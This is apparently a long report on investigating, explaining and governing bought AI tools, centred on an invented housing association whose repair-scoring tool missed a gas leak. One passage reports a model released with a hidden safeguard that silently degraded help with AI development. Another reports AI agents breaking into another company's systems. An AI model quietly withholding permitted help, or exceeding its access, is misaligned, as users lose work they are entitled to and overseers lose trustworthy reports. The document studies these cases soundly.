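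Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow that a harmful output can come from an attack, a fault, or a model working as designed. The last of these seems the most likely explanation for the missed gas leak. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold and have not evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy a machine's memory before its disks, because the memory is lost when the machine is switched off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, starting with what disappears soonest:

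1. the memory of the chips that run the model, including its activations
2. the full text assembled for the model
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the working memory of the host computers
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document store
7. saved records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and its history

The chips may overwrite activations before the request finishes. The assembled text is usually lost when the request ends, unless the vendor's software saves it. Weights and training data last much longer, but the provider holds them. The party that first notices the harm therefore often has the least access to the evidence that would best explain it.

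The association controls the document store, so it could destroy evidence by deleting the 2019 policy. But leaving the policy in place would endanger other tenants. The association should make a dated copy of the whole store, then delete the policy from the live tool the same day and use the copy for the investigation.

### Replaying the request

To find out whether the old policy affected the score, the vendor can replay the request from the saved text. The vendor needs to do this many times because scores vary between runs.

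1. The vendor sends the saved text to the model 20 times, with the old policy included and the original settings. The tool scores the message below 50, which counts as routine, in 14 runs.
2. It sends the same text 20 times without the old policy. The score is below 50 in 1 run.
3. It alternates between the two versions, so that any change on the provider's side during the test affects both about equally.

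The rates of wrong scores, 14/20 and 1/20, differ by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 36 to 81 points based on the Wilson intervals for the two rates. If the policy made no difference, the 15 wrong scores would fall at random among the 40 runs, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 25,000 times. If the true rates were 70% and 5%, a single run of each version would give the same rank 32% of the time, and the vendor might then have wrongly cleared the document.

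This is strong evidence that the old policy contributed to the error, on the version of the tool now running. If the rates of 70% and 5% also applied on the day of the report, the probability that the tool would have ranked the message correctly without the policy is at least

(0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 ≈ 93%

The true figure could be much lower, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. The policy and the filter both contributed to the error. The filter would have caught the message if it had looked for descriptions of gas as well as the word "gas", so the association and the vendor each have something to fix.

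In the experiment, removing the old policy also made the text shorter, which could itself have changed the score. The vendor can check this with 20 more runs that replace the old policy with the current one or with an unrelated passage of the same length.

The replay doesn't explain why the model gave the old policy so much weight either. Perhaps the passage was undated, or the vendor's instructions tell the model to follow any policy it receives. Further replays could test both explanations, for example by adding "replaced in 2023" to the passage. They would show which changes prevent the error, but not which internal computation produced it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates contextual causes, such as instructions planted in an input, from cognitive ones, such as misunderstanding a request. The replay revealed a contextual cause, but a cognitive one may also have contributed.

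The association also cannot be sure that the version running on the day of the report behaved like the one it tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that links an output to the model version, settings, documents and servers that produced it. Without this record, the association has to assume that it tested the same version that produced the wrong output.

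### Records a replay needs

| Record | Why the replay needs it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full text sent to the model | To send the same request | Until the request ends, unless somebody logs it |
| Exact model version | To test the model that gave the score | Until the provider retires it, after 16 months for one version of GPT-5 |
| Settings, such as the temperature | To reproduce the amount of random variation | Until the vendor next changes them, unless it saves them with each request |
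| Document store | To test why the search chose the old policy | Until the next upload or deletion |
| Results from other software, such as the job history | To rebuild the text if the vendor didn't save it | Until somebody updates the job |
| Versions of the form and filters | To replay the whole tool, not only the model | Until the next release, unless the vendor keeps old ones |
| Original score and reason | To recognise the error when it recurs | As long as the association keeps its repair records |

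Replaying the model's part of the process requires the input text, the model version and the settings. If the vendor didn't save the input text, it can try to rebuild it from the other records, but one missing passage could change the result. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses, and provide them to investigators on request.

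The model provider's logs are a poor backup. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, unless the law or another need requires longer. These logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies, so a vendor can't count on getting a copy. OpenAI's log service for enterprise customers also keeps data for 30 days, and customers must download it continuously to keep it longer. If the tenant complains after six weeks, OpenAI will normally have deleted both sets of logs.

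Some customers have arranged for the model provider not to keep such a copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps no prompts or responses from eligible API customers after processing a request. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy of keeping data for 30 days. Zero retention protects tenants' privacy, but it leaves the vendor's own log as the only record of the full text.

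### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow three investigations of the invented case in which a financial advice firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has grey-box access, compares its logs, documents and tool-call records. It finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded checks on transactions ran as configured. Its conclusions carry medium confidence.

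The model provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used for fine-tuning, later training that adapts a model to a particular use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this finding high confidence. The regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm passes on. It can show by experimenting on a substitute model that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the model or its inputs caused it. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model, and its conclusion carries low confidence.

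The firm's negative result is useful because replays can rule out a suspected cause as well as confirm one. If the association's 40 runs had produced one wrong score with the old policy and one without it, the association would have had to look for another cause, perhaps in the vendor's instructions.

The three confidence levels are illustrations rather than measurements. "High confidence" seems generous for the provider's finding, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The firm would also have to rely largely on the word of the company whose model caused the harm. The transcripts may still firmly establish what the assistant wrote to clients, even though confidence in the regulator's account of the cause is low.

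### Faults that only the provider could find

An operator can't find a temporary fault on the provider's servers by replaying a request after the provider has fixed the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks.

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
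- On 25 August, a wrong setting made some servers occasionally give a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the text. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

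A vendor's log for an affected request would have looked normal, with the right text, settings and model name. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so one customer might have seen repeated failures and another none. If requests had instead been routed independently, with 0.8% going to the wrong servers, 20 replays would have had a 15% chance of reaching one of those servers at least once (1 − 0.992<sup>20</sup>). Replays after the repair would not have reproduced the error.

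Anthropic itself took weeks to find the faults. Users began to complain in early August, and the company started investigating late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not reported. Even with full access, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but it removed the new code from that model as a precaution. Operators that promptly report specific bad answers therefore help the provider as well as themselves.

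Other faults come from the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes made in March and April, none of which affected the API. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The third added an instruction to keep answers short.

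Anthropic confirmed the effect of the third change by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring how each line affected performance, much as the vendor removed the old policy from the repair request. One set of tests showed a 3% drop. Twenty runs would not reliably detect an effect that small. An investigator needs about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%.

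An investigation sometimes finds several small causes instead of one large one. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex reported finding no large fault that would explain users' complaints of a steady decline, but several smaller ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and accuracy fell when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug in token selection, which affected under 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, which no customer could have done.

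A provider may also deliberately weaken answers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less helpful with advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company had disclosed it in a 319-page system card. After criticism from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. A repair request would not have triggered the safeguard, but an operator whose work did trigger it would have found only a poor answer in its logs.

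### When outsiders investigate a provider

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and report that the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance.

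OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. According to METR (2026), the company suggested other changes, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before OpenAI published it.

These terms don't mean the findings are wrong. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a statement from the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This assurance is valuable because the researchers had seen the material before the redactions, but it covers only what they had time to examine.

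The researchers could not query the main model, so they could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the same situation with one detail changed. That limited what they could establish about causes. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. For the missed gas leak, the association's vendor could at least run the request another 40 times.

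## What must an organisation be able to explain, and when may it use a tool it cannot explain?

The law seldom requires an organisation to explain a tool's internal computation. More often, it requires the organisation to tell people that it used a tool, which facts about them mattered and how they can challenge the result, and to check that the tool works. A housing association can do much of this for a bought tool, but some duties require information that only the vendor has, or that nobody has.

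The association's two tools come under different rules because one ranks repairs and the other scores new tenants on their risk of rent arrears. For the EU law below, we assume that the association operates in Ireland.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The customer, whom the courts call CK, used that right.

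According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also sent her a score suggesting very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to a second court, whose expert thought she should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

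The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. The Court said that for a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

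That last option suits an operator with black-box access. If the vendor lets the association submit altered records, the association can give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation. But the Court did not say that this is always enough. If the Austrian courts establish that CK's actual profile differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference, and a list of alternative inputs wouldn't do that.

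A plausible reason that played no part in the decision doesn't describe the principles "actually" applied, so an operator can't safely pass on a language model's written justification for its score.

### How the Court treated trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found that this conflicted with the GDPR.

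The association therefore can't end a dispute with an applicant by saying that the vendor considers its method confidential. The association might not have that information itself, but the GDPR lets authorities demand information from processors as well as from the organisation in charge. Processors are companies that handle personal data on another organisation's behalf, and a vendor will often be one.

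This procedure deals with secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet presumably had a formula a judge could inspect in private. If the arrears score came from a large language model, the judge could obtain the vendor's instructions and the full text sent to the model, but there would be no formula a person could follow. The Court didn't have to decide what a company must provide in that situation, though its remark about complexity suggests that the company would bear the risk.

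The right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. An association that rejects everyone with a risk above 0.60 is therefore unlikely to escape the rule by having staff click "confirm". It is less clear whether a nine-day wait with a leaking ceiling is serious enough. The rules may also change, since a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

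### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to tools it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses in this class, including some in employment, education and access to essential services. The arrears tool may fall under the entry on assessing creditworthiness. The repair tool probably isn't on the list, because the entry on emergencies covers services such as ambulances and fire engines, not plumbers.

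Kowalski describes draft European Commission guidelines under which human involvement doesn't affect the classification, so the association couldn't take the arrears tool off the list by having staff review every score. An exception covers tools that do a narrow or preparatory task without materially influencing decisions, and the vendor assesses for itself whether its tool qualifies. The Act doesn't allow this exception for tools that profile people, as arrears-scoring tools do.

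Three articles of the Act matter most for explanations. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that sells the finished tool, which here means the vendor rather than the company that trained the model.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Date for Annex III tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor, to the operator | A tool transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output, with instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight | 2 December 2027 |
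| 26 | Operator | Following the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, telling people about the tool | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Operator, to the person affected | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |

None of them requires anyone to describe what a model computes internally. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a tool's instructions to cover its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must include information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable". A vendor could argue that this doesn't apply to a model nobody can explain, but the vendor would still have to meet the article's unqualified requirement that operators can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

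An operator can mostly meet the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* without access to the tool's internals. If it has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. For the association's tools, the vendor controls the most useful logs, so the association could comply with this duty and still lack the record it needs to investigate an error.

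### Was Article 86 postponed?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26, now apply to stand-alone high-risk tools from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation doesn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a new date, so the article applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

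The Article 86 right may have little practical effect yet. It applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the rules that make a listed tool high-risk are among those postponed. A rejected applicant could argue that the list already exists and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The association could reply that no tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. Both readings are arguable, so a cautious operator would prepare now to answer requests for an explanation.

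Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk tools already on the market before the new rules start only if the design later changes significantly. A recital in the European Parliament and Council regulation extends this exemption to further copies of the same product sold after that date. The high-risk rules therefore might not apply to an arrears tool the association buys in 2028 if the vendor first sold the same design in 2027. The recital doesn't say whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

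Once it operates fully, Article 86 will cover decisions that the GDPR right leaves out. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a tool's output, including those where a person makes the final choice, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right (European Commission, *Article 86*). BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Telling an applicant that "an AI tool assisted our staff" would describe the tool's role but hardly help them find a mistake.

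### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant can get the specific principal reasons, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary says the reasons must be factors actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason.

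The duty is to explain the main factors, and the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed.

| Compared with | Average for income | Average for history | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 12 | Income, by 10 points |
| Applicants who just passed | 14 | 13 | History, by 8 points |

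Either factor could lawfully come first. The choice of reference group changes the answer, as it does for SHAP, even though the scoring formula is simple enough to calculate by hand.

A lender with a more complex model may not be able to identify the factors reliably. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use an algorithm if it prevents them from giving accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A lender that relies on an after-the-fact approximation of its model must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In a 2023 circular, the Bureau added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real one.

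Both circulars are guidance, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of each circular before citing it. Their withdrawal wouldn't remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

### Banks and bought models

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The section on vendor products in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys. It says the bank should still learn about the model's design, development data and performance, have somebody validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank should also document and justify any changes made to fit the model to its own business.

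A bank can hardly assess a model's development data without having it, so the bank would depend on the vendor's description. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. A bank can make that comparison without seeing inside the model. The guidance also acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation.

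The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act over many steps) as too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a vendor's credit-scoring formula but not a language model that summarises the same applicant's file, even though the bank probably understands the language model less.

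### Scores that a school district couldn't check

The Houston Independent School District in Texas bought scores from the software company SAS and used them to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Each score was SAS's calculation of how much a teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, the district didn't verify the scores, and an expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce them. The district had also told staff that to correct a mistake in one teacher's score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

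The teachers' union sued, mainly claiming that the district denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away something important, because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial and rejected the others. In the judge's view, SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

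The case settled, so no court finally decided whether the district had broken the law. It also concerned a public employer, so it wouldn't bind a private landlord. Still, the teachers were asking for a way to check that their own scores were right, not for a theory of how the software worked. Neither they nor their employer could check the scores.

### Current rules in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, UK organisations have had more freedom than those in the EU to make important decisions without meaningful human involvement, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about any decision made this way, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts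 may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

Public bodies also have to consider how their decisions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether the facial recognition software it had bought was biased by race or sex. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer had refused to share details of its training data. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but it didn't relieve the police of their own duty. The police could have tested for unequal error rates without the training data by running the software on enough photographs of people from different groups.

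### Where the duties exceed an operator's knowledge

| Duty | What an operator can usually supply | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure actually applied (GDPR) | The data it sent, its own rules, the effect of changing an input | The vendor's instructions and the route from data to score |
| Give the principal reasons (US credit) | The factors, if the formula is readable | Proof that an approximation identified the right factors |
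| Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | How staff used the score, and what else they considered | Why the score was high or low |
| Understand a vendor model's design and data (SR 26-2, the US bank guidance) | Its own tests and outcomes | Most of the development data |
| Let people check a score (Houston) | The inputs and a fresh human assessment | A way to recalculate the score |

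Vendors could close most of the gaps in what an operator knows by disclosing more. Even then, the operator might not be able to learn how the tool turns data into a score or why it gave a particular score. Whether it can depends on the kind of model, so an operator that has to give reasons for individual decisions should find out before buying whether the tool lets it do so. It may have to choose a simpler tool.

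### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would itself be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If an explanation is right for 90% of people, nobody knows which 10% it is wrong for.

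Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate. In one of her examples, using data from Florida, a model with three rules did about as well as COMPAS, the US reoffending tool. It predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anybody with more than three. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

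The argument is strong for tools like the arrears score, because their inputs are a short list of meaningful facts and anyone with the data can train a simple model to compare with the tool. Readability alone isn't enough, because a vendor can keep even a simple formula secret, as Epic did with its first sepsis model. A readable rule may also be unfair, as one based on age and sex shows, but people can at least see what they are objecting to.

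The argument is weaker for tenants' messages. The readable alternative to the repair tool is probably a list of words and phrases, and a rule that looked for "gas" missed the message from the tenant who smelled rotten eggs. The association could add that phrase within minutes, but it couldn't anticipate everything tenants might write. Rudin's proposal doesn't rule out a language model here if it performs better than the list, which somebody has to test.

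### The case for well-tested tools

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often rightly values results over explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories have also supported many treatments that didn't work. If patients do better with an unexplained tool that has passed rigorous tests, insisting on a less accurate one that doctors can understand would harm them. London limits this argument to uses for which somebody has shown that the tool is accurate.

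The comparison with drugs is limited because AI tools are less stable. A tablet contains the same substance in Michigan as in Oregon, and its maker can't change the formula overnight. But the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, and a language model can change through an unannounced update. London's standard would therefore require tests at each site and after each significant change, not just one successful trial.

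Accuracy tests can miss a dangerous rule, as a pneumonia study from the 1990s shows. One model, whose rules the researchers could read, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed care. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same rule.

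London could answer that predicting outcomes in old records doesn't show that a tool makes good decisions, and that a proper trial would have exposed the problem. That is correct, but patients in the trial would bear the risk until somebody noticed. The repair tool could fail in the same way. If old reports of gas smells rarely led to large repairs because engineers came within the hour, a tool trained on repair costs might learn that gas smells aren't urgent. Surveyors' judgements of urgency are a better standard to test the tool against than repair costs.

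Prescribing a drug also differs from making a decision about someone in what has to be explained. Nobody owes a patient an account of why aspirin works, but a rejected borrower or a dismissed teacher may have a right to the reasons for the decision. A low average error rate doesn't provide those reasons.

### Accepting some opacity with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a position between these two. They think financial regulators may have to let banks use complex models that are hard to explain, if these perform better and the banks manage the risks. Where banks use such models to calculate capital, the money they must have to absorb losses, regulators could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set an output floor. They also want regulators to train their staff to assess AI.

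An output floor limits how far an unexplained model can lower a result. Under the international Basel III rules, the total that determines a bank's required capital can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives:

result = max(model's figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank has to use 72.5. This limits the damage if the model is wrong, and regulators don't need to know why it produced 60. The association could similarly give any message that mentions water near electrics a score of at least 80, whatever the model's output. Like the gas filter, this rule would protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

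Regulators disagree about how well a firm must understand a model it buys. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan accepts validation based on the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every large language model, since even their makers don't fully understand them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find it ironic that, when rules scale with risk, the models that are hardest to explain get higher risk ratings and so face the strictest demands for explanation, which they are least able to meet.

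The paper's proposal is weakest where it requires superior performance, because vendors will readily claim it. Suppose the association tests the repair tool and a readable list of rules on the same 400 urgent requests. The tool misses 12 and the rules miss 20. If 6 requests are missed by both, the tool alone misses 6 and the rules alone miss 14. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still happen about 12% of the time, so 400 requests aren't enough to show that the tool is better. If the same proportions held for 1,600 requests, the evidence that it is better would be strong.

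The association could use both tools. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which the paper summarises, suggests that firms could use complex models only to challenge simpler ones. If the association ranked each request by the higher of the two scores, it would miss only the 6 requests (1.5%) that both tools got wrong. However, more of the routine jobs would look urgent, and staff would have to read them. Staff could tell a tenant which rule had raised a score, but not why the language model had raised one.

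How much opacity an organisation can accept also depends on whether anyone can check a decision without the tool. A tenant who disputes a score of 35 can ask for a surveyor, who can look at the ceiling the same day. An applicant rejected for a predicted risk of arrears can't prove they would have paid, because they never get the tenancy. The association therefore has much more reason to insist on a readable formula for the arrears tool, even if a more complicated one predicts slightly better.

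## How should the limits be written into governance documents?

A register or board paper can still be in use after everyone who remembers the tests behind it has left. The association found that the repair tool missed 3% of urgent requests. Six months later, a board paper may describe the tool as "97% accurate" without naming the version tested or mentioning that nobody counted false alarms. The association can reduce this risk by keeping each claim and its conditions together, so that people copy both.

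### What each claim should contain

A claim about an AI tool needs six parts:

1. the claim itself, narrow enough for somebody to check
2. the evidence, such as a test, a log, a replay or a vendor's statement
3. who produced the evidence
4. the version, dates and conditions it covers
5. what remains unknown
6. what the organisation does because of that

For the miss rate, with invented dates and version numbers, the association could write:

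> The repair tool scored 12 of 400 urgent requests below 50, a miss rate of 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Our surveyors tested version 3.4 from 5 to 9 October 2026 on a random sample of the past year's web requests. We have not tested it on requests that staff type in from phone calls. Until we do, staff rank those themselves.

The same form works for evidence the organisation did not gather itself. For example, it could write, "The vendor reports 94% agreement with human surveyors. It has not told us whose requests it used, so we do not rely on the figure." This statement is accurate even if the 94% turns out to be wrong.

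People most often leave out the last two parts. The association can limit the unknowns it lists to those where a bad answer would change what it does.

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests that when a bank has to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. This advice also suits generative AI, although the guidance doesn't cover it.

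### Undisclosed, untested and unknown to anyone

"We don't know" can mean that the supplier hasn't told the association, that the association hasn't tested the tool, or that nobody knows, and each calls for a different action.

| Kind of unknown | Example | Action | When to delete the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed by the supplier | The vendor's hidden instructions | Ask in writing, offer confidentiality, and make disclosure a condition of renewal | When the association has read them |
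| Not yet tested by the operator | How many routine requests the tool scores as urgent | Name a tester and set a date | When the results are in |
| Not known to anyone | Which internal computation produced a score | Limit what the score can decide, and add checks that need no explanation | When research produces a reliable method for this model |

Confusing the different kinds of limit leads to poor decisions. If the association records the tool's false alarm rate as unknowable, it will never run a test that might take two surveyors a few days. If it treats the model's internal computation as a trade secret, it may waste its bargaining power seeking an explanation the vendor doesn't have.

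The association can usefully ask the vendor, "Do you have this information, does your model provider have it, or does neither of you?" If the answer is "neither", the association should look for support in published research.

One question often contains several unknowns. The association can't fully explain why the leaking ceiling scored 35 because the vendor hasn't disclosed its instructions, the association hasn't tested whether "pouring" would have scored higher, and nobody can fully trace the computation. Listing these unknowns separately shows that the association can do something about the first two.

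Lost evidence should have its own label, "not recoverable". If the vendor deleted the text of a request after 30 days, neither disclosure nor testing will bring it back. The recorded action should be to keep the text of future requests for longer.

### Common statements and supported versions

| Common statement | What is wrong with it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool's decisions are fully explainable." | Nobody can fully explain the model's computation | "We can show what the tool received and returned, and test which changes alter the score. Nobody can fully trace how the model computes it." |
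| "The log shows why the gas smell scored 30." | The log shows only that the model received an old policy | "The log shows what the model received. Replays indicate that the old policy made a low score much more likely." |
| "The vendor has confirmed there is no bias." | An assurance isn't a test, and no test can rule out every bias | "The vendor reports no bias but has not shared its tests. In ours, broken English lowered the rank in 18 of 200 pairs and raised it in 6." |
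| "The tool is 97% accurate." | The 3% covers only urgent requests | "The tool missed 12 of 400 urgent requests. We have not measured false alarms." |
| "A person makes every decision." | Staff book in order of score, often without reading the message first | "Staff can change any score. They read low-scored requests that mention certain dangers, but not all the others." |
| "It's a black box, so nobody can say what happened." | Logs and replays can establish a good deal | "We don't know the internal computation. We know what the model received, and that removing the old policy changed the results." |

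The last statement exaggerates ignorance, which can be as misleading as exaggerating knowledge. It also conveniently spares the association from asking for the log.

Statements about bias are particularly hard to get right. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, uses a model to detect fraud in requests for advance payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a published fairness assessment, concludes that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination", but also refers to measured disparities. In Computer Weekly, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch describes DWP's tools as "riddled with bias" according to the department's own assessments. Neither phrase indicates how large the disparities are. A better summary would name the groups, give the rate and margin of error for each, and explain why the department accepts the difference.

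### A register entry for the repair tool

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Gives each web repair request an urgency score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Staff book contractors in order of score. The tool cannot book, cancel or close a job. |
| Owner | Head of Repairs |
| Suppliers | The vendor runs the product, including its instructions, search and filters. Another company provides the language model. |
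| Version | Product version 3.4. We know the model's name, but not whether the provider can change the model without renaming it. |
| Missed emergencies | Our surveyors' test of 5–9 October 2026 found 12 misses in 400 urgent web requests: 3% (1.7% to 5.2%). At 5,000 urgent requests a year, that means about 85 to 260 misses. The test came before the changes listed under "Incident". |
| Effect of wording | In our test of 200 paired requests on version 3.4, the tool ranked the broken-English version lower in 18 pairs and higher in 6. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. |
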